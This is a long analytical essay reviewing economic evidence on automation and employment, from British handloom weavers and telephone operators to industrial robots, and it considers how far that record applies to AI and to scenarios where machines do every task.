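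Job churn was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period Deming and colleagues measured, even though computers spread through nearly every workplace. One reason is that few people still worked in farming, so few farm jobs were left to lose. Blue-collar work was still shrinking, from about 40% of jobs in 1960 to 20% in 2010, but fewer large shifts happened at once than in the middle of the 20th century. The 2013 forecast looks poor because churn in the 2010s was among the lowest in 140 years.

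But churn between broad groups misses many changes within them, such as a bookkeeper switching from ledgers to a spreadsheet. It also measures only numbers of jobs, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation had large effects on relative wages in much of this calm period.

The calm seems to have ended around the pandemic. Deming and colleagues find more churn between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly more again when they extend the comparison to 2024. Several trends contributed:

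- Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023.
- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.
- Low-paid service work stopped growing.
- From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 points of employment, and high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4.

Part of this increase in churn comes from measuring over longer periods. The new periods last 12 and 14 years, while most of the earlier ones last ten, so change has more time to build up. The pandemic also closed many workplaces for reasons unrelated to technology. Deming and colleagues treat the faster pace as a possible early sign of disruption by AI and leave open whether it will last.

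### Where new work came from

Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, is hard to observe directly. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) found a way to date it with an index that Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The index lists around 30,000 occupational titles. When staff repeatedly see a title that fits none of them, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

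The researchers compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and kept only titles that seemed to describe new work. They did not count "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already there. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. Titles were added once a job had become common, which can be long after somebody first did it. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before "airplane designer" appeared.

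By this measure, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and a million people work in it, the method assigns 600,000 of them to new work. Autor and colleagues checked this against the complete 1940 census, where they could read what people had written. Occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the method may overstate new work in occupations with many new titles.

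Estimates for single decades are even less reliable. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used the same data to calculate that jobs with titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4% of employment in 2000. Jeffrey Lin, the economist who pioneered the method, had estimated new work's share that year at 4.4%.

The 60% also does not mean that 60% of the jobs of 1940 disappeared, because the bureau rarely removes old titles from the index. Many of the new titles describe a speciality within older work, such as "fingernail technician", which entered the index in 2000. Others, such as "sommelier" and "drama therapist", probably arose more from higher incomes and changing tastes than from machines.

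The figure also doesn't show that automation created the work. Autor and colleagues tested whether it did by comparing the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, as a patent for a mail-sorting machine would. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, as a patent for a more efficient solar panel would, because the panel gives electricians something new to install. Some patents counted as both.

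New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, but automation did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. These results held when the researchers used only the variation in exposure that came from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier. The damage from automation seems to have grown since 1980, while the benefit from augmentation has not, though Autor and colleagues say their measures are too rough to be sure.

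This weakens but doesn't refute the argument from rising incomes, which tends to credit automation with the jobs that followed it. A machine that makes flour cheaper leaves families with more to spend on restaurants, which then hire more waiters. A comparison of occupations exposed to automation with others would not show that the machine led to those jobs.

The new work has also changed in quality. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Among people without a college education, new low-paid work in personal and health services filled most of the gap left by the decline in new middle-paid work.

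### Old firms and new firms

Esposito and Zhang looked for new work in new companies instead of new job titles. Both work for micro1, an AI company, so they have an interest in concluding that AI will create jobs. They used Census Bureau data on employers to divide firms into those that had employees before 1978 and those that first hired in 1978 or later.

By 1998 the later group employed 45.7 million workers, or 42% of all payroll jobs. Employment at the older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. Each year's new firms still had about 80% of their initial employment five years later.

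These numbers show that a count of layoffs at established companies leaves out the jobs created at newer firms. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the numbers don't show that computers created those jobs. Any 20-year period would produce a large group of newer firms, and a restaurant that opened in 1985 counts the same as a software company.

They examine automation more directly by comparing 84 industries, using Autor and colleagues' patent measure. The table shows how employment differed in industries with one standard deviation more exposure to automation, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978. Standard errors are in brackets.

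| Year | Firms operating before 1977 | Firms that entered from 1977 on |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |

In exposed industries, employment at established firms fell behind within four years, and new firms had made up almost none of the loss. That early loss is statistically clear, though 1982 was also a year of deep recession. The estimated gain at newer firms in 1998 is smaller than its standard error, and by then the estimated loss at older firms is also too imprecise to be statistically clear. It is plausible that losses came first and new jobs later, but only the early losses are clear in the data.

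The AI analysis covers 72 industries from the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to early 2026. Workplaces that were already open lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, no faster than in the previous three years, and new workplaces added more jobs than that. Industries more exposed to language models lost slightly more, by 1.1 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference can't be distinguished from zero. New workplaces did not hire more in the more exposed industries.

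Esposito and Zhang's model can explain this result. In the model, AI lets existing businesses produce the same output with fewer hours of work and makes more new products worth developing. Existing businesses need time to find more customers, so hours of paid work fall first and recover later. If AI's efficiency gain arrived all at once, hours would drop by 4.6%, which the data rule out. If it spread over seven years, closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours would fall by at most 0.23%, too little to detect. But Esposito and Zhang point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

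The model also can't test for technological unemployment in Keynes's sense, because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can.

### Why farming lost jobs and health care gained them

The number of jobs in an industry depends on how much customers buy as well as on how much each worker produces:

growth of jobs ≈ growth of quantity sold − growth of output per worker

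If a machine halves the labour needed to grow a tonne of wheat and the price falls by half, farmers have to sell twice as much wheat to keep everyone employed. Farming gains jobs if sales more than double and loses them if sales grow by less than that.

Demand for food was always likely to grow more slowly than output per farm worker, because people can eat only so much. Belbase and Zulkarnain report that American households spent 43% of their budgets on food in 1901, 24% in 1960 and 13% in 2017. If a family's total real spending rose sevenfold while food's share fell that much, its spending on food only about doubled, and some of the increase went to restaurants and food factories instead of farms. Output per farm worker grew far more. Deming and colleagues report that steam power alone made threshing more than a hundred times as productive. Farming therefore lost nearly all its jobs while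 harvests kept growing.

Families spent the money they no longer needed for food on other things, and the industries that supplied those things hired workers. Deming's example is health care, where spending rose from 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17%, even though medicine had become far more effective. In his view, technology reduces total employment only when it satisfies people's wants, and the wish to live longer is hard to satisfy.

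The contrast with farming is useful but not quite fair. Health care employs so many people partly because machines have taken over relatively little nursing and other personal care. If they took over much more, demand would have to grow far faster to keep the same number of people employed. Belbase and Zulkarnain note that no economic principle requires new jobs to match the number lost.

### What the totals leave out

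Mary Daly's claim that no technology has ever reduced employment on net depends on what employment would have been without the technology, which nobody has observed. A steady unemployment rate is weak evidence for the claim, because other forces push the rate back towards normal. When unemployment rises, the Federal Reserve usually cuts interest rates, and some people accept lower pay to find work. Over decades, the number of jobs mostly follows the number of people who want one. Automation could therefore reduce the demand for labour and lower wages without reducing total employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation cut the real pay of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% is compatible with full employment.

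Totals also can't show whether the people who lost jobs were the ones who filled the new ones. Farming's share of employment fell by 20% to 25% a decade, or 2% to 3% a year. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of them retire each year, so farming could have shrunk at that pace through retirement alone, as long as farmers' children found other work. In practice, some farmers retired and others lost their land, but the census shares don't distinguish between the two.

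The country had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, but a million more people stocking shelves and filling orders, many of them in online retailers' warehouses. Combined employment in these jobs rose, but here too the figures don't show how many of the new warehouse workers had once worked in a shop.

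## What happened to workers whose jobs were automated

Nearly all the good evidence on what happened to individual displaced workers comes from the past hundred years, but people on both sides of the argument usually begin with an older case, the British cotton industry.

### Handloom weavers and British wages before 1840

Spinning machines at first helped handloom weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but 300 by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). Cheap yarn meant more cloth to weave, and thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up weaving at home. Then the power loom spread. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820, and their real wages more than halved.

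Weavers' pay fell by about 60% relative to factory pay. War and bad harvests kept food prices high for much of this period, but that can't explain the relative fall, because weavers and factory workers bought the same bread. Overcrowding in the trade may explain some of it, since weaving was easy to learn. By the usual estimates, Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers, so the looms probably did not cause the whole collapse by that date, though they made a recovery impossible.

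Few weavers left the trade, and their numbers did not fall until the 1830s. According to MIT's summary of the research, this was because cotton factories grew too slowly before 1820 to employ many of them, and no other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many of them lived. Some also turned down better-paid factory work because they disliked the conditions and did not want to lose control over their day.

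Economic historians disagree about whether British workers in general had a similar experience. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared average real wages with output per worker:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's explanation, the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested them, and once the country had enough capital to use the new methods fully, wages grew with productivity. By this account, the long wait for higher wages was due to how the economy grew rather than to war and bad harvests.

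Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, replied that output had grown too little for much of the gain to have been withheld from workers. Better estimates of GDP show that output per worker rose by 38%, rather than 46%, between 1780 and 1840, and grew by less than 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770. Population was also growing at a rate that would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so even a small rise in wages was good by comparison.

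Crafts also adjusted wages with two different price indexes. Wages adjusted for the prices of what workers bought lagged behind productivity until the 1830s and then began to catch up. Wages adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper, had overtaken productivity by 1850. The labour share depends on the second comparison, so Crafts finds that it rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen found that it fell to 44%. The first comparison, however, is the better guide to living standards.

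People now use both versions in arguments about AI. In *Automation and its enemies*, Frey and Rahbari rely on Allen to argue that the Luddites, who smashed textile machines, were not irrational, because the gains went to other people. ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, uses Crafts to cast doubt on the claim that innovation enriches only the well-off. It quotes his figures for 1770 to 1820, when output per worker rose by 16% and wages by 12%. The gap was wider in the next two decades, and over the whole period from 1770 to 1840 output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as wages.

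Estimates of how much average wages rose between 1780 and 1840 differ, with rival series showing increases of 35% and 46.5%, but nobody disputes that weavers' pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson also quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, who accept that wages eventually caught up with productivity but note that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime.

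### Telephone operators replaced by the dial

In 1920 a telephone caller usually had to ask an operator, almost always a young woman, to connect the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the largest employer in the United States. Over the next twenty years, exchanges serving more than half of the country's telephones switched to dialling, which let callers connect their own calls.

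In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied cities of up to 100,000 people, where telephone service usually switched to dial all at once. Of 2,845 such cities, 261 had switched by 1940, at widely different dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939.

To trace individual operators from one census to the next, Feigenbaum and Gross had to deal with the fact that most women changed their surname when they married. They used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch, whose users had already linked many women's records before and after marriage. They then matched each operator with about five working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race, marital status and number of children. The effect of the dial is the difference between two gaps:

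effect = (operators − neighbours, in cities that switched) − (operators − neighbours, in cities that did not)

A local slump that hurt all working women equally would not change the first gap, so it would not look like an effect of the dial.

Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators and 4 points less likely to have any job. Those who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less, and were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census did not record wages until 1940, so these pay figures are based on the median earnings of women in each occupation. They exclude any pay a woman lost by starting again at the bottom of a new occupation.

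Only about four in ten of the women in the sample, operators and neighbours together, were still working after ten years, so a drop of four percentage points means that roughly a tenth fewer operators had a job. Combined with the 5% lower pay, this implies that the operators' average earnings were about 14% lower than they would otherwise have been. This is a rough calculation, and it averages the loss over many women who would have left the switchboard anyway.

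Among telephone operators whose jobs were automated, women over 25 lost the most. A decade later, they were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Roughly half of the older women who lost a switchboard job they would otherwise have kept had no job. Telephone work was one of the few careers open to women at the time, and many of the older operators had risen to senior positions.

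A smaller survey, published by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor in 1933, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

The next generation did better. After a switch to automatic dialing, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired. Yet later cohorts were no less likely to have a job. Growth in secretarial and restaurant work replaced almost all the lost operator jobs, though the restaurant jobs paid less. Typical pay across the occupations of young working women was about 1% lower after the switch, and 2% lower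 for those under 21.

This suggests that the local economy adjusted well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The lost switchboard jobs were only 0.66% of all young women in the group. The estimated change in the share working was +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, so the data can't quite rule out that nothing replaced those jobs, though the growth of secretarial and restaurant work makes that unlikely. The effect on wages is harder to judge, because the data are compatible with either a 10% rise or a 10% fall.

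Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for the young women who would have become operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the jobs. Telephone companies often raised their rates when they introduced the dial, and it saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. In the cities where the Depression was most severe, however, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial, so this kind of adjustment seems to need an economy in which firms are hiring.

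### Robots and local employment

In *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the unit of study is a place. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, and asked whether employment fell more where local industries were more suited to robots. Their measure of exposure is roughly:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry)

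They took the shares from before the robots arrived. They used the number of new robots in European industries, which were ahead of American ones in adopting them. A problem specific to American car makers might lead them both to cut jobs and to buy robots, but it would not change how many robots European car makers bought.

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. If 60% of people have jobs, a thousand workers live among about 1,670 people, so a fall of 0.39 percentage points means six or seven fewer jobs for each additional robot. Some of these jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, where people spent less because they or their neighbours had lost work.

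Other zones gained because robots made the goods they bought cheaper. A comparison between zones can't measure a benefit that reaches all of them, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it with a model of trade. Including this benefit, they estimated that each additional robot reduced national employment by 3.3 jobs, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs, less than 0.3% of American employment. The local estimate comes fairly directly from data, whereas the national one depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

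The study also doesn't track people who lost their jobs. A fall in local employment can mean that factories dismissed workers, or that they hired fewer school-leavers while older workers stayed until retirement. A German study distinguishes between these two cases.

### Workers in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, applied a similar measure of exposure to robots to Germany, where factories used many more robots per worker. The study combined this measure with individual workers' official employment records. Areas with more exposure lost factory jobs but gained as many in services, so total employment did not fall.

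People who already worked in factories exposed to automation became more likely to stay with their employer. Many moved to new tasks in the same plant, often in better jobs. Those affected were mainly young people entering the labour market, who found fewer openings in manufacturing, and more of them went to university instead of into vocational training. Nearly the reverse happened at the telephone exchanges, where existing workers bore the losses and newcomers found other work.

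James Bessen and co-authors studied automation of all kinds at Dutch firms in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023). These firms report what they spend on automation, and the spending tends to come in bursts. The researchers took people who had been at a firm for at least three years when a burst came, and compared them with similar people at firms whose burst came later. Both groups worked for firms that automate at some point, so they are more alike than workers at automating and non-automating firms would be.

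Over five years, workers at firms that automated lost a total of about 9% of one year's earnings. They were more likely to leave their firms, and lost income mainly through days without work, not through lower daily pay. Older workers lost more, and unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the loss. Workers at firms that invested in computers instead had no such losses.

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), by Per-Anders Edin and co-authors, uses Swedish records to follow people who in the mid-1980s worked in occupations that later shrank sharply. It compares them with people of similar age, education, pay and ability in other occupations. By 2013, the first group had earned 2% to 5% less in total. Those who had started among the lowest-paid in their occupation had earned 8% to 11% less. Lower pay and more time in unemployment and retraining each account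 for part of the loss.

The Swedish loss is a percentage of 28 years' earnings and the Dutch loss is a percentage of one year's, which makes the Swedish loss sound smaller. A 2% loss over 28 years is more than half a year's pay, and a 5% loss is 1.4 years' pay. The Dutch workers lost less than a tenth of a year's pay, but Bessen and co-authors followed them for only five years.

### When people lose their jobs outright

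All three European studies average over people who kept their jobs and people who did not. Earnings fall far more for people who lose their jobs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at shrinking firms in the early 1980s still earned about 25% less several years later. Those firms were shrinking for many reasons, including recession and imports.

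In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska estimated how much technological change contributed to the fall in people's earnings after they lost their jobs. They used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers wanted, especially computer skills, had changed in each occupation, then compared the earnings of people who had lost jobs in fast-changing and slow-changing occupations. They attributed 45% of the average fall in earnings to technological change.

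One explanation for why workers earn less after a layoff is that jobs like their old ones now require skills they don't have. An office worker who has used the same system for 15 years may find that every vacancy in her occupation now asks for software she has never learned. She can still get a job that uses her older skills, but in an occupation that pays less. New technology can therefore increase the earnings a worker loses after a layoff, even if it didn't cause the layoff.

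### Why the losses differ

| Who was studied | Loss of earnings | Loss of employment | Years followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British handloom weavers | Real wages more than halved | Little before the 1830s | 14 |
| US telephone operators | Typical pay of their occupations about 5% lower | 4 points; about 7 for women over 25 | 10 |
| US commuting zones, per robot per thousand workers | Wages 0.77% lower | 0.39 points | Places only, 1990–2007 |
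| German factory workers exposed to robots | No general loss; some moved to better jobs | None; more stable jobs | Up to 20 |
| Long-serving staff at automating Dutch firms | 9% of one year's earnings in total | Fewer days in work | 5 |
| Swedes in declining occupations | 2–5% of total earnings; 8–11% for the lowest-paid | Somewhat less time in work | 28 |
| Americans who had lost a job | Technology accounts for 45% of the fall | All had lost a job | Up to 3 |

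Some of the variation comes from who is counted as affected. The Dutch average loss of 9% of a year's earnings covers everyone who had been at the firm for three years, most of whom stayed, so a few people could have lost far more. If one worker in ten had borne the whole loss, that worker would have lost 90% of a year's earnings.

The speed of change matters too. AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone operation nationwide, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), but an operator in Lawrence lost her job on the day her city switched. Many of the Swedes had years to retire or move to another occupation as their own shrank.

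Older workers usually lose more, as they did in the telephone and Dutch studies. Their skills are often specific to one occupation or firm, and they have fewer working years left to benefit from learning new ones. The German incumbents are the main exception, apparently because their employers retrained them or moved them to other tasks.

The availability of other local jobs helps explain the extremes. The Lancashire weavers had almost no other work to turn to, whereas young women in most American cities in the 1920s could become typists or waitresses. Young women did worse where the Depression had removed those openings.

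The welfare state may partly explain why losses were smaller in Europe. Sweden has spent heavily on retraining, and German works councils, which represent employees inside firms, make dismissals harder and more expensive. But the studies also cover different machines, periods and groups of workers, so the table can't show how much institutions contributed. Germany's job protections may also have shifted some of the losses from existing workers to young people who never got a factory job.

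### Separating automation from trade and recessions

Robots spread through American factories in the same years as Chinese imports, and both reduced factory employment. A study that only followed dismissed factory workers would mix the two effects. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) suggest studying older cases because the effects of recent technology are still incomplete and are hard to separate from those of trade and offshoring.

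The telephone study best separates the effects of automation from other causes. Nobody could import the work of connecting a local call, the machine did exactly the same job as the operators, and the operators' neighbours lived through the same recession. AT&T chose which cities to automate mainly by size, because large networks overwhelmed the switchboards, and employment had followed similar trends in cities of similar size before the switch. However, the study covers only one occupation, made up mostly of young women, at a time when many of them stopped working after marriage.

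Acemoglu and Restrepo rely more on statistical controls. They found that exposure to robots was only weakly related to imports from China and Mexico, to offshoring and to the decline of routine work. Zones that later had high exposure had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. The results also hold without the car industry, which uses 38% of all industrial robots. The data end before the 2008 recession, so the recession could not have affected them. A shock that hit the same industry in Europe and America, and led firms in both to buy robots, could still bias the estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for such shocks and found none that explained the results.

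The Dutch study compares firms that automated early with firms that automated later, which removes the effects of recessions that hit both groups at once. The comparison can't fully rule out that firms automate just when something else changes, such as losing a large customer or getting a new manager. This is less likely because workers' earnings in the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand.

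The Swedish and job-loss studies isolate the effects of automation least well. An occupation can decline because of imports or changing tastes as well as machines. Edin and co-authors reduced this problem by looking for declines linked to technology, and they used old employment forecasts to account for what workers could have expected. Braxton and Taska measure changes in required skills, which can result from new software that helps workers as well as machines that replace them. Both studies are good evidence of what workers lose when their occupation declines or its skill requirements change, but their figures don't estimate the losses from automation alone.

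### How a large loss disappears in the average

Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000, and pay grows by 2% a year. One of them loses her job to a machine and takes another at $30,000, a cut of 40%. The effect on the average is:

share of workers affected × size of their loss = 1% × 40% = 0.4%

Average pay that year rises by about 1.6% instead of 2%. If her pay then grows at the same rate as everyone else's, the average grows by 2% a year from the second year on, and after ten years it is 21.4% higher instead of 21.9%. The difference is about ten weeks of growth, which is too small to see on a chart covering a century.

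But at 2% growth a year, her own pay will take almost 26 years to get back to $50,000. If she was 45 when her job was automated, she will probably retire before then.

Such losses are hardly more visible in average pay when they happen every year. If a different 1% of workers suffers the same cut each year for ten years, a tenth of the workforce is affected, yet average pay still rises by 17%. The losses would affect the median even less, because most workers near the middle never lost a job. A rising average is therefore not evidence that displaced workers recovered.

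### The gains of later workers

Defenders of the argument from rising incomes can reasonably reply that the displaced are few and their losses end when they retire, while the gains reach everybody else and continue for generations. In the example, the displaced worker loses $20,000 a year. If the machine raises the pay of the other 99 workers by 0.5%, or $250 each, they gain a total of $24,750 a year. Few people today would give up modern living standards to have saved the handloom weavers' jobs.

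The reply is persuasive about technology as a whole, but weaker about any one machine. For example, the dial made telephone calls barely more efficient, and the young women who came after the operators were not visibly better off because of it. The reply also treats later generations as one group. Schneider and Vipond agree that more jobs were created than destroyed over the past two centuries, but warn that technological shocks may have left some places and families behind for more than one generation.

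The reply also depends on an assumption about compensation. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. In the example, a tax of about $202 on each of the other 99 workers would cover the loss and leave each of them $48 ahead. But a change passes the test even if no one pays the compensation, in which case one worker loses $20,000 a year while the other 99 gain $250 each.

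Compensating displaced workers is hard partly because later generations gain the most from automation, and they can't send money back to a worker who loses her job in her fifties. A government could borrow to pay her and let future taxpayers repay the debt, but support has usually been partial. Dutch benefits covered only some of the lost earnings. For decades the United States ran a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lost jobs to imports, but it had no equivalent for people who lost jobs to machines.

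Frey and Rahbari add a practical reason to compensate displaced workers. If these workers expect nothing in return for their losses, they and their neighbours may vote to block the technology, and later generations would not receive its gains either. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of Americans favoured limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work.

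## How far the record can be applied to AI

Past automation went together with rising pay and high employment, although workers in early industrial Britain waited decades for higher pay. This record is a guide to AI only if the conditions behind it still hold: machines took over some tasks and left others to people, they spread over decades, new tasks appeared that people did better than machines, and cheaper output led customers to buy more.

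### Which tasks AI leaves to people

A parcel-sorting machine raises the demand for drivers because it can't deliver the parcels it sorts. Nearly every machine in the historical record was similarly limited to a narrow set of tasks. Even with the computer, which took over calculation and filing, people still had to write out exactly what it should do.

AI is much less narrow than earlier automation, since one model can write software, draft a contract and answer a customer's complaint. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that new models complete longer and longer software tasks. They also think AI is already speeding up research, citing the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

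The old pattern could hold even if AI is powerful. Most jobs combine many tasks, and when a machine does nine-tenths of a job, the last tenth limits how much gets done and becomes more valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's example of a restaurant, somebody still has to carry out the plates. Data on how people use AI gives this some support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations by what users ask of Claude, Anthropic's model. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but held up or grew where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Among workers over 40, this second kind of use was associated with slightly faster job growth.

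If machines do nine tenths of a worker's tasks, the remaining tenth protects her job only until machines can do that too. Her pay may rise until then, so high pay in a partly automated occupation is poor evidence that the occupation is safe.

### The comparison with electricity

Slow adoption gave workers time, because retirement alone can absorb a loss of roughly 2.5% of jobs a year. A technology could in principle remove a fifth of all jobs without dismissals if the losses were spread over 30 years, but not if they came within five.

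In her February 2026 speech *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly compared AI's timetable with electricity's (Daly 2026). By her account, nearly a century passed between Michael Faraday's and Joseph Henry's work on electric current in the 1830s and the productivity boom of the 1920s. Commercial lighting came in 1879, and factories began to give each machine its own motor in the 1900s. She dates the foundations of AI to the 1930s to 1950s, data-driven machine learning to the 1990s, and the general public's access to 2022, when ChatGPT was released. On whether AI will take as long as electricity, she answers "maybe, but we are already well into it".

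The comparison gives different forecasts depending on the starting date. Counting a century from AI's origins puts its boom between the 2030s and the 2050s. Electricity's boom came about 40 years after commercial lighting, and counting 40 years from the release of ChatGPT puts AI's boom in the early 2060s.

Daly's better point is that firms have to change their processes as well as their tools. Several lenders use AI to review the documents in a loan application, which saves time but leaves the rest of the process as it was. She likens this to a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old floor plan. Surveys suggest that many firms haven't taken even this first step. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, whereas McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The Census sample represents all firms, very few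 of which are large corporations, and the two surveys may have different definitions of "use". Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI little or not at all.

There are still good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric power did. People can use it without wiring a building, and close to half of American workers had tried it within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Unlike electric motors, an AI system that can plan and write software could also do some of the reorganising that took factory owners decades. Physical limits would remain, since data centres need power stations and grid connections, which are slow to build.

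### New tasks and higher demand

About 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940, so AI will probably create some new work too. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Much of the expected growth is in health care, construction and management, and consists mostly of existing kinds of work. The report also estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave shrinking occupations. Only about one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

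The objection is that AI could learn the new tasks too. In the past, people kept a new occupation for a long time because somebody had to invent a machine to do the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a faster process, in which workers produce data as they work and AI systems trained on that data take over the work. Some companies already collect data on how their employees work, and others build simulated offices, with an email inbox and a web browser, in which an AI system can practise a whole job. If a system needed only a year to learn each new task, the task would provide people with only a year of work.

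Radiology is a good recent example of higher demand. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026), Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, says that people expected AI to make radiologists useless, but hospitals now want more of them because each one can read far more scans. By the formula that explained the decline of farm jobs, if each radiologist reads twice as many scans, hospitals must order at least twice as many to keep them all employed.

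Cheaper output helps workers only while producing it still takes some of their labour. If hospitals let AI read scans alone, for example, ten times as many scans would create no work for radiologists.

### If machines could do every task

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming, and he expected the role of people in production to shrink in the same way. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules at the start of the twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960. Harvests kept growing over that period, but the work a horse could do was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

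Economists usually argue that comparative advantage will keep people employed. Even if machines are better at everything, they can't do everything at once, so it makes sense to leave people the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest. This is correct, but it guarantees only that people can find work at some wage, which may be too low to live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but engines replaced most of them once their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them.

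Wages depend on what machines cost, since no employer will pay a person $30 an hour for long if a machine can do the same work for $8. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) worked out several possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines take on increasingly complex tasks. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, although output keeps growing. Wages can also fall earlier if machines take over tasks faster than firms can build the equipment that makes the remaining workers productive.

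Pascual Restrepo (2025), Acemoglu's co-author on the studies of robots and tasks, reached a somewhat milder result in *We Won't Be Missed*. He calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall without it. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottlenecks, and people keep at most some of the work that growth doesn't depend on. Workers then add to output just as extra computers would:

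output = value of a unit of computing × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing power. When the economy has 900 units, workers supply the equivalent of 100 out of 1,000 and receive 10% of output. When it has 99,900 units, they receive 0.1%. Output has risen a hundredfold, but wages haven't changed. As computing power keeps growing, a wage comes to equal the value of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of output approaches zero.

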